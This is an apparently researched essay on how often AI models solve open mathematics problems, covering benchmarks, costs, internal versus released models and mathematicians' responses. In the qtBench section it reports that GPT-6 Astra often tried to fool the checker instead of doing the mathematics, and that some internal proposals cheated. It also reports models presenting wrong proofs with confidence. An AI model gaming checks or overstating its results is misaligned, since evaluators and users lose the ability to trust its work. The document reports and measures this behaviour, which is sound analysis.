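OpenAI's average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per October result covers only the successes. An estimate of the time needed to obtain a solution also has to include the failures, because nobody knows beforehand which attempts will succeed.

If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the model used 12,000 hours to obtain 372 results. That would be about 32 hours per result and about 51 hours per full solution.

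Even these figures are probably too low, because failed attempts tend to be longer. A run can stop when it finds a proof, but otherwise it often continues until the budget runs out. In OEIS Open, the conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 solved cost an average of $10 each, while failures usually reached the $50 limit. The 147 successes therefore cost about $1,470 and the 345 failures up to $17,250, which comes to as much as $127 per conjecture solved.

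OpenAI has not said how long its failed attempts in October took. If they also took five times as long as the successful ones, each result would have required about 150 hours, including failed attempts.

The same adjustment applies to the ten results of August. A post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed for the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this as the price of each solution, but it could also be the total for all ten. Either way, the real cost per solution was fifty times the advertised one if the rumour of 500 attempts is true and each failure cost as much as a success.

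### Problems with answers that a program can check

OEIS Open requires a Lean proof for every success. Two other tests use problems whose answers are specific formulas or objects, which a program can check directly.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems from the research literature. Many require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate approximately, such as the value of a complicated integral, about 1.77425. The model proposes a formula, and a program calculates the formula's value and compares it with the known digits, normally to 20 places. The model receives at most five of these digits, which makes it harder to find a formula by trial and error. A language model also checks each answer for forbidden shortcuts, such as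 a numerical calculation disguised as a formula.

Other HorizonMath problems require an object that improves on the best published one, such as a denser packing of spheres, or an object that nobody has found, such as a Hadamard matrix of a size for which none is known. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. It can be extremely hard to find, but a program can check it by comparing the rows.

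Wang and colleagues tested models from seven families on a list of problems, and most scored under 10%. Some of the problems already have known solutions and are there to calibrate the test, so a model's score can be higher than its success rate on open problems. The test produced six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3% of the list for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43% of Adamczewski's sample, so the choice of problems can greatly change a model's apparent ability.

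Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, professional mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they would like to see solved, and rate how much a solution would matter, from moderate interest within a subfield to a major breakthrough. Each problem has its own checking program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that each model gets four runs per problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per run. A solution counts in the main results only after the program accepts it and a mathematician confirms it.

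Adamczewski notes that Epoch expects 10% to 40% of the problems to have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model would score only 60% to 90% on this test. The checking programs are also hard to write. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because the programs for checking them could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A developer with access could check many answers in private and announce only the correct ones, so Epoch's own runs are a more reliable source for a success rate. Until September, Epoch credited AI only with fully autonomous solutions and counted the rest as human work. It changed this policy after several cases in which people had solved a problem by actively directing an AI.

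HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems are easy to score because they include only problems whose answers a program can check. That excludes most open problems, which ask for a proof that something is true in every case. For example, a single nontrivial zero off the critical line would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis, but no list of zeros on the line could have proved it. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release are counterexamples, so a test of this kind could have included at most about a fifth of the results.

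A program that checks objects also can't recognise a proof that no such object exists, so a model that proved there was no Hadamard matrix of the requested size would get no credit. When a formula matches to 20 digits, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but Wang and colleagues still treat the formula as a conjecture until someone proves it.

OEIS Open avoids these difficulties because Lean can check a general proof and the model may either prove or disprove a conjecture. But Adamczewski could include only conjectures that Lean's existing library can express, perhaps with a few short additions. A model also scores nothing if it finds the right argument but can't write it in Lean.

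### First Proof

In First Proof, human experts judged general proofs written in ordinary language. In the first round, in February 2026, the eleven organisers gave everyone about a week to answer their ten problems with AI, according to *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026). They wanted a deadline too short for people working without AI. One organiser, Lauren Williams of Harvard University, said she and a co-author had needed longer than the deadline allowed to solve her problem.

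The organisers first tried the problems on publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The technology site The Sociable reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review. Williams saw the same behaviour in the entries, saying that a model produces a solution about 90% of the time and sounds confident about it. Daniel Litt looked over many of the proofs people were sharing and found most of them bogus, though he thought a few might be correct.

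Failures on First Proof problems take up more of other people's time than failures in OEIS Open. Lean rejects a faulty proof automatically, whereas a specialist has to read a plausible but wrong proof of a First Proof problem to find the error. If two out of ten proofs are right, the specialist reads five for each correct one.

OpenAI appears to have done better with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports attempts at all ten problems, so this time the company did disclose how many it tried. It at first thought six of its proofs were likely to be correct, but The Sociable reports that mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. OpenAI later claimed perhaps five correct proofs, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

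Five correct answers would be a success rate of 50%, but the model did not work alone. OpenAI said that it had given the model limited supervision and that, for some problems, people had picked the best of several attempts. According to The Sociable, the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. The Stack describes the work as a "chaotic sprint" in which people's prompts broke the rules. OpenAI said that a simple, automatic way of prompting would now be enough. That could be true, but the February answers are not evidence for it.

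Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the ten were a random sample of similar research problems, a score of five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%.

In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians refereed proofs from four AI systems. Jin and colleagues report that AI solutions to seven of ten First Proof problems passed independent expert refereeing. They don't say which round this was, but the formal refereeing suggests the second. The seven appears to be a total for all the systems together, so it's possible that no single system solved all seven. For example, if four systems each solved a different two of the ten problems, they would solve eight in total, but each would have a success rate of only 20%.

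| Problems and model | Attempted | Solved | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| October release, OpenAI's internal model, including partial progress | About 4,000 | 372 | About 10 |
| October release, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | About 16 |
| August results, OpenAI's internal model, by rumour | About 500 | 10 | 49 |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8, $50 per attempt | 492 | 147 | 2.3 |
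| OEIS Open sample, Claude Fable 5, $200 per attempt | 100 | 44 | 1.3 |
| HorizonMath, most models | 113 | Under 10% | More than 9 |
| First Proof, first round, OpenAI's internal model with human help, by OpenAI's count | 10 | Perhaps 5 | About 1 |

The models with the fewest failures per success either worked on easier problems or had human help, and OpenAI's October model almost certainly worked on the hardest problems in the table, so the last column is not a ranking of the models.

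### What the published papers leave out

Individual mathematicians and smaller companies are also solving open problems with AI, and their preprints give some idea of how often. Jin and colleagues surveyed preprints from March to August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantial mathematical contribution by AI. Such papers made up 1.4% of mathematics preprints in March and 14.1% in the first 20 days of August.

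The survey describes 71% of its 717 entries for named open problems as fully resolved and another 13% as partly resolved. The fully resolved entries are 329 proofs of the original statement and 181 disproofs.

The 71% is not a success rate, because mathematicians hardly ever write a paper when the AI fails. If someone spends an evening asking ChatGPT about a conjecture and gets nowhere, a survey of preprints can't count that attempt. The survey also relies on authors' descriptions of their own results, so it counts a wrong proof as a resolution if its author believes it.

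"Named open problem" also covers a wide range. The survey found the year a problem was first posed for 329 entries, fewer than half of the total, and only 92 of those problems date from before 2000. Many of the others may have had few serious attempts, though a recent problem can still be hard.

Without data on failed attempts, it is difficult to say where AI is most useful. Combinatorics has by far the most papers with a substantial AI contribution, 397 out of 3,382, compared with 42 out of 2,195 in numerical analysis. AI models may be better at combinatorics, or combinatorialists may try them more often and be readier to admit using them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. A count of failed attempts in each field would help a great deal.

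### When one solution is enough

A solution to a famous problem can matter however often the model failed on others. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, defends the October results similarly, although he is answering people who complain that the theorems have no immediate use. He knows of no direct practical application for any of them, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, and that some of those would be useful. His argument does not depend on how many of the 4,000 problems the model left unsolved.

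Epoch AI calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. For example, OpenAI found its disproof of the unit distance conjecture during a broader effort to test its models, which presumably failed on other problems. Those failures don't affect the validity of the disproof, which outside mathematicians checked, and this one success is enough to show that AI can settle a question of that importance.

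Famous problems also make some kinds of selection harder. A developer that searches thousands of obscure questions may find a few that are open only because nobody has tried them. It won't find such a question among famous problems like the Riemann hypothesis or the unit distance conjecture, because generations of specialists have already tried the easy approaches. Solving a famous problem therefore shows real ability, even if the developer tried many others first.

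How much a low success rate matters depends on how valuable a solution is and how hard the attempts are to check. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000, one in a hundred succeeds, and Lean rejects the failures. A solution then costs $100,000 on average, which would be a bargain for a Millennium Prize problem but far too much for one of Erdős's minor questions. If the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead, specialists might have to read a hundred long arguments to find the correct one, and few would agree to do that.

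The argument fails when people use one success to predict the next. In September, OpenAI ran its model on all six remaining Millennium problems and solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. That was a historic achievement, but it gave no reason to expect solutions to the other five within the month. It was also weak evidence of how the model would perform on an ordinary research problem, on which nobody would spend millions of dollars. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt at an unpublished conjecture would learn more from the model's failure rate on similar conjectures, at a similar price, than from the Navier–Stokes proof.

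## Do the models on sale perform like the models in the announcements?

Mathematicians could not buy access to OpenAI's October model. OpenAI wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. They could use GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale a month earlier. On a set of open problems in combinatorics, GPT-6 Astra produced no accepted solutions, while OpenAI's internal models produced at least seven.

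### What a customer may not get

Even with the same model, a customer can get worse results than the developer did, partly because the developer can run the model many times on each problem. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on the very hard problems with known answers in its FrontierMath benchmark, running it 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of these problems in a single run and 46% at least once in the 32 runs. Extra runs helped less and less, and going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. A customer could pay for 32 runs too, but would then have up to 32 different answers and no answer key. Lean can identify a correct formal proof, but most questions people ask an AI can't be checked this way.

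A model's performance also depends on the software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model its task, passes on its actions and may help it keep track of earlier work. EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case involving ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with a different one called a provider adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Both scores are real, but a company that builds its own software around the model can't assume it will get the higher one.

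Developers can also use far more computing power than a subscriber, such as the 10,000 agents run on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they can call on experts. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI prompted several versions of its model while it was still in training. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising. After experts had commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. They also had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT to verify and tidy the text. OpenAI disclosed all this and admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. A customer with one model and no experts would probably have done worse.

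### The case of o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about such differences began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI previewed its o3 model. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every model then available solved less than 2% of FrontierMath. He said OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer.

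OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

Epoch suggested possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and the two tests used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's published results from December had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. Chen had also mentioned the aggressive settings. But most people remembered the 25%, and the o3 model sold in April did not reach that score in Epoch's test.

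The model had probably changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the December preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* lists changes in architecture and training data as possible causes. If so, a customer could not have matched the preview's performance just by letting the released model think for longer.

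The benchmark's funding also caused a dispute. FrontierMath's problems came from more than 60 mathematicians, and Epoch introduced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the funding became public only when OpenAI announced o3's record. In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

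According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set of 50 when it published the explanation. The contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more.

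Critics suspected that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the answers. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side said there was a "verbal agreement" not to use the material for training. One reader replied that Epoch should get the agreement in writing, and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. If it had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model would probably have benefited too, but it scored only 10%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* offers some mild further reassurance. It compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch had held back. On the three easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25%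 and 55% respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. But Epoch had held back only 53 solutions in the easier tiers and 20 in Tier 4, so the comparison could have missed a small advantage.

These scores are far out of date. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch's results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on a revised Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the revised Tier 4. At these scores, the benchmark barely separates the best models, so comparisons have moved to previously unsolved problems.

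### A benchmark in combinatorics

*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of such problems called qtBench. It has 29 problems that were open when the team chose them and one solved problem for calibration. They come from a part of algebra that produces polynomials such as 1 + 2q + q² + q³. The coefficients here are 1, 2, 1 and 1. Since these are all positive whole numbers, they could be counts of something, and the usual task is to find out what.

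Mathematicians know what the coefficients of this polynomial count. There are five ways to go from the bottom left corner of a 3-by-3 grid to the top right, moving only up or right and never dropping below the diagonal. The coefficients count these paths by the number of whole squares between the path and the diagonal. One path has no squares, two have one, one has two and one has three. Finding a rule like this can be very difficult, and it took mathematicians eight years for a related family of polynomials in two variables.

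An AI submits a short program that calculates its rule, and a checker compares the results with the known polynomials. The AI doesn't have to prove that the rule always works. A model can cheat by using the coefficients that its rule is supposed to explain. For example, it could list the five paths in any order and assign 0 to the first, 1 to the next two, 2 to the fourth and 3 to the last. The totals would match, but the rule would explain nothing. An AI judge therefore reads every program that passes the checker, and a mathematician should review those that the judge approves. In a trial on 102 made-up programs, half of them designed to cheat, the judge classified every one correctly.

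Cainelli and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra two hours per problem at its "High" reasoning setting. None of its solutions passed both the checker and the judge. Its reasoning records showed that once it decided a problem was too hard, it often stopped working on the mathematics and tried to fool the checker instead.

OpenAI's internal models did much better. The collaboration began in July 2026, and the models eventually proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of the solutions genuine. Seven are rules of the kind the problems asked for, and three are counterexamples showing that no such rule can exist. In one counterexample, the polynomial has a coefficient of −528 in a case beyond those the benchmark covers, so that coefficient can't be a count.

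| OpenAI's 21 proposals | Number |
|---|---|
| Genuine rules | 7 |
| Genuine counterexamples | 3 |
| Clear cheating | 4 |
| Still under assessment | 7 |

Of the remaining 11, only four are clear cases of cheating, which Cainelli and colleagues describe as having no mathematical value. They have not finished assessing the other seven, six of which came as written descriptions without a program to run. One of those concerns a famous, decades-old problem about why certain two-variable polynomials stay the same when the variables are swapped. Cainelli and colleagues say that the AI-written material is poor and takes a lot of work to understand. The count of ten may rise when they finish.

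The fairest comparison is seven to zero, because the seven genuine rules passed both the checker and the judge, and none from GPT-6 Astra did. This count excludes the counterexamples because the checker accepts only rules.

Even the seven-to-zero result doesn't isolate the difference between the models, because OpenAI used its own scaffold, and Cainelli and colleagues don't report how long OpenAI's models worked or how many attempts they made. GPT-6 Astra might have solved a few problems with two days instead of two hours. This hardly matters to customers, who had access to neither the internal models nor OpenAI's scaffold, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how quickly the models themselves are improving.

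### How long released models take to catch up

A few cases allow a rough estimate of the gap in months.

| Internal result | Released model with a comparable result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| o3, over 25% on FrontierMath, December 2024 | GPT-5, 29% in a single run, August 2025 | Under 8 months |
| Gold-medal score at the olympiad, July 2025 | Four models with full marks in a private test of the 2026 problems | At most about a year |
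| Ten open problems solved by an internal version of Astra, August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About a month, if the released version is as good |
| October release, October 2026 | None at the time | Unknown |

The first row is the clearest. GPT-5 beat o3's disputed record in a single run, without aggressive settings. It had come out by 9 August 2025, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called it underwhelming (Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*). The problem sets differed, and another released model may have passed 25% sooner, so the true gap could be shorter.

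The one-month gap for Astra is less certain. Willison quotes OpenAI describing the August model as "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", and GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September. But an internal version can differ from the one on sale, as happened with o3. Checking would require giving the released model the same ten problems, but their solutions were online by September.

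A model on sale may occasionally perform as well as the one in the announcement. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argued that a model available at the time could already find the disproof. But the disproof was easier to find after the announcement, because everyone then knew to ask for a counterexample. Before that, someone might have spent weeks asking a model to prove the conjecture.

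Released models have therefore taken between a month and a year to catch up, and probably less than eight months in most cases. That delay is short for a buyer planning a few years ahead, but long for a mathematician who subscribes the day after reading about a result. Cainelli and colleagues expect tools as good as OpenAI's internal ones to become widely available soon, which is plausible given how quickly earlier gaps closed.

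### Does mathematical ability carry over to other work?

The day after the October release, Marcus objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model was a step towards general intelligence or a "clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that works only where a computer can check the answers. This matters to most customers, who don't need to settle open conjectures. They might reasonably assume that a model capable of proving famous theorems will also be better at writing contracts or fixing software.

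Marcus (2026) gave a fuller argument after the Riemann proof, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He wrote that mathematicians have Lean and, in Mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people spent years formalizing, while medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was extraordinary but led to little outside chess.

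Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the October model on other work, but there is plenty of evidence about GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, shortly after its release. Each index below combines several tests. The indexes use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, mathematics | 170 | A new record |
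| Epoch AI's index, software engineering | 164 | Claude Fable 5.1: 167 |
| Epoch AI's index, overall | 166 | Claude Fable 5.1: 164; GPT-5.6 Sol: 162 |
| Artificial Analysis, coding agents | 67 | Claude Fable 5.1: 70 |
| Artificial Analysis, general intelligence | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |

The Epoch figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the rest from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The last row is the best evidence for Marcus's view. OpenAI had just used an internal version of Astra to solve ten open problems, but the released model only equalled its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a general index, and Sol cost less than half as much per token. A customer who upgraded because of the mathematics could easily have been disappointed.

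However, the same model was within a few points of the best in every row and led Epoch's overall index, so its abilities extend beyond mathematics. The table shows that ranking first in mathematics is a poor guide to ranking first elsewhere. It can't show whether training on mathematics caused the model's other abilities, because OpenAI also trained it on other things.

Automatic checking doesn't explain the pattern very well either. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the model to do best in fields where a computer can verify the answers. Software engineering is one of them, because code can be tested automatically, but Astra was behind there. Lean also seems to have played a smaller part in the Navier–Stokes proof than Marcus's account suggests, because OpenAI's agents found the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalized it afterwards. Lean may still have been important in training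 the model, but OpenAI has not described that training in detail.

Results on tests of professional work are similarly mixed. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, but not mathematics. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% when the test launched in early November 2026. Later that month OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra took first place, though it was weak at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's models are therefore strong in several fields where Lean is no help.

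But a model can lead a ranking without doing a job well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that topped its index.

Marcus was right that the October results alone are weak evidence about other kinds of work, but the suggestion that such a system might have "no generality whatsoever" looks much too pessimistic for the models that outsiders can test. His point about checking is stronger on whether the answers can be trusted. On qtBench, GPT-6 Astra often tried to cheat when a problem was too hard, even though its instructions explained what counted as cheating. The checker and the judge were there to catch it, but a customer who asks for a market analysis would have to notice any cheating without them.

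## What should developers disclose, and what do they disclose?

On 29 September 2026, nine mathematicians asked AI developers to publish the prompts behind every mathematical result they release. A week later, OpenAI released its 372 result families and included the prompts for ten of them. No law or professional body required it to publish prompts.

Mathematicians had spent much of the year working out what they wanted from AI developers. Some mainly wanted honest and complete announcements. Others wanted developers to stop testing their models on open problems, and more disclosure would not satisfy them.

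### What mathematicians object to

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. A working group spent eight months drafting it with comments from other mathematicians. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

One of the working group's concerns is that companies announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without a paper, so the news reaches the public on "market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate it. The group thinks this leads reporters to overstate what the software did and understate the human work behind it. It also objects to companies treating success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", it advises governments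 to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

Most of the declaration's practical requests are about openness. It asks authors to describe the software and computing power they used, take responsibility for errors, and try to find and credit the earlier work behind a result. It says mathematicians who collaborate with companies should follow the same rules and be free to criticise company policy. The working group also fears that companies will influence which problems get attention. As Scientific American explained in June, a company may prefer questions that show off its model, even if the answers matter little to mathematics.

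Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal made a broader complaint on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), followed about a week of discussion. They argue that companies' use of open problems to measure their models is "detrimental" to mathematics and the people who practise it.

The medallists say mathematicians valued famous problems because a solution used to be a sure sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook, and some ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. Solving the problem was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians get the answers without the understanding that used to come with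 them. The medallists also point out that supervisors choose problems to train their students, and that rushed announcements leave no time to write a proof up properly or cite earlier work.

The signatories ask mathematicians, the companies and society to address the problem urgently, but they do not list what the companies should disclose. They do not dispute that the companies' theorems are true. More than 7,200 people had signed within five days.

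Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now had conflicted feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and thought the situation had since become much worse.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which launched the same week, goes furthest. Its founders write that the AI industry "has chosen mathematics to advertise the capabilities of their products" without regard for the consequences. The association asks members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. Members can also promise to keep AI out of their core mathematical work (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026).

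The association condemned OpenAI's October release of more than 700 files the day after it appeared. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote in the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

### Which objections could disclosure answer?

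Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer whose AI answered Amsel's question about consecutive numbers, makes a full disclosure. Its paper is clear and credits the 1941 article that already contained the answer. It also posts the prompts, the cost, a Lean file and a list of the 399 problems its model failed to solve.

Most of the Leiden working group's complaints about publicity would no longer apply to Larkspur. Readers could judge for themselves how much the result matters, how much the AI contributed and how often it fails. The medallists' complaint about missing citations would no longer apply either.

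Their main objection would remain. A doctoral student working on Amsel's question would still have lost a thesis topic, and nobody would have gained the skills that come from a long attempt at the problem. The Association for Human Mathematics would also object, because it opposes producing mathematics by automation even when a company does it openly.

The two disagreements are easy to confuse because the same people often raise both. A developer can't answer a complaint about a misleading announcement by pointing out that its theorem is true. Publishing the prompts also doesn't address the objection that the company should have left the problem alone.

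The claims about disclosure are also much easier to test than the claim that AI solutions leave mathematicians with a poorer understanding of their subject. Anyone can check whether the prompts were published. Finding out whether understanding has suffered could take a decade, and the effect of AI would still be hard to separate from other changes during that time.

### Is solving problems harmful in itself?

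Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, chose not to sign the declaration, but he agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The differences between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the differences between those are always 2. For cubes, a third round of subtraction always gives 6. When he later studied polynomials at school, he understood them better because he had found this pattern himself.

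Gowers rejects the claim that understanding is the goal and solving problems only a means to it. In his view, mathematicians range from those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding to those who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He worries that the declaration implies that a large share of mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

He also discloses that OpenAI gives him free access to its Pro models and sometimes lets him try new ones a few days early, but has never paid him. His own research group in Cambridge has been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how humans do it, and language models have removed much of the reason for that work. He writes that, if anything, this should make him hostile to them.

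If many mathematicians want answers for their own sake, a company that supplies correct ones gives them something they value, so "detrimental" is too sweeping. But Gowers's argument doesn't remove the worry about training, because students need practice problems whether they care more about answers or understanding.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". His best point is that mathematicians already rely on arguments that no single person has fully absorbed, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and fills thousands of pages. They also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. He argues that a computer-checked proof by an AI would be one more tool of this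 kind. He adds that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is an interesting discovery too.

Nguyen compares the change to navigation, where finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge with great rewards, and now anyone with a GPS receiver can do it without expertise. But a sailor needs only the ship's position, while a mathematician who wants to use a proof's method elsewhere has to know how the method works.

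The other reply is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU, who agrees with the medallists about understanding but is "completely dissatisfied" with their declaration. Doğan answers "Well, of course" to the complaint that companies have different aims from mathematicians, and argues that it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing results when universities have spent decades judging people by how much they publish. Doğan wanted the medallists to propose new ways of rewarding mathematicians. This is a fair criticism, because mathematicians could change how they hire and promote people without OpenAI's cooperation.

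In a response to the Association for Human Mathematics, Scott Aaronson says he wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to behave better, but he considers the position that "no one should spoil our fun" untenable. He imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested all his strange identities. He gives three reasons for rejecting the position. First, it comes with no argument that restraint would benefit the public, as opposed to mathematicians' careers. Second, anyone may try to solve an open problem, even a corporation that people hate. Third, a ban would be unenforceable, because anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription will soon have access to these abilities.

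The medallists' public-interest argument is that science and technology depend on mathematical ideas, which people have to understand before they can develop them into something useful. Aaronson partly agrees, since he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but unlike them, he thinks people can start from an AI's proof.

Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry that results are rushed out before they are properly understood and credited, but they don't think that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful. They argue that this will happen with or without approval, because anyone with access to the models can do it, and that research institutions should work out how to adapt. They themselves gave ordinary coding agents a few broad topics in optimization and physical science, but no ideas, and within weeks had more output than they could review in months.

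Their argument is strongest for problems that a commercially available model can solve. Few organisations could have paid for 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, so restraint by the largest developers might have delayed that proof. But released models have usually caught up with internal ones within a year. A delay of that length could save a student's thesis but would not preserve the old way of doing mathematics.

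OpenAI defends the practice on different grounds, writing in October that it needs to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for scientists. Developers need hard tests, and open problems are hard to cheat on because no answer exists for the model to memorise. That justifies trying the problems, but not a publicity campaign for the results. Keeping the solutions secret would be worse, though, because mathematicians would then waste years on questions a company had already settled.

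### How the advisory group began

After the medallists published their declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The group, called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), introduced itself on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results that the company had just announced but not shown.

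The AGMAI website lists nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer had signed the medallists' declaration and Gowers had refused to, so the group began with some internal disagreement. The group offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, and publishes its recommendations.

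Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, gives evidence that the group is independent. Its members are unpaid, and nobody else takes part in their discussions. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical, legal and communications support. Apart from ordinary confidentiality, the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

Hairer knew that the companies could ignore the advice, and he thought it naive to expect them not to try to spin it for publicity. But he believed recent releases had combined important results with "abject levels of scholarship", and that mathematicians could hardly complain if they refused to explain how to do better. Turning OpenAI down would also have let the company portray them as "out of touch luddites".

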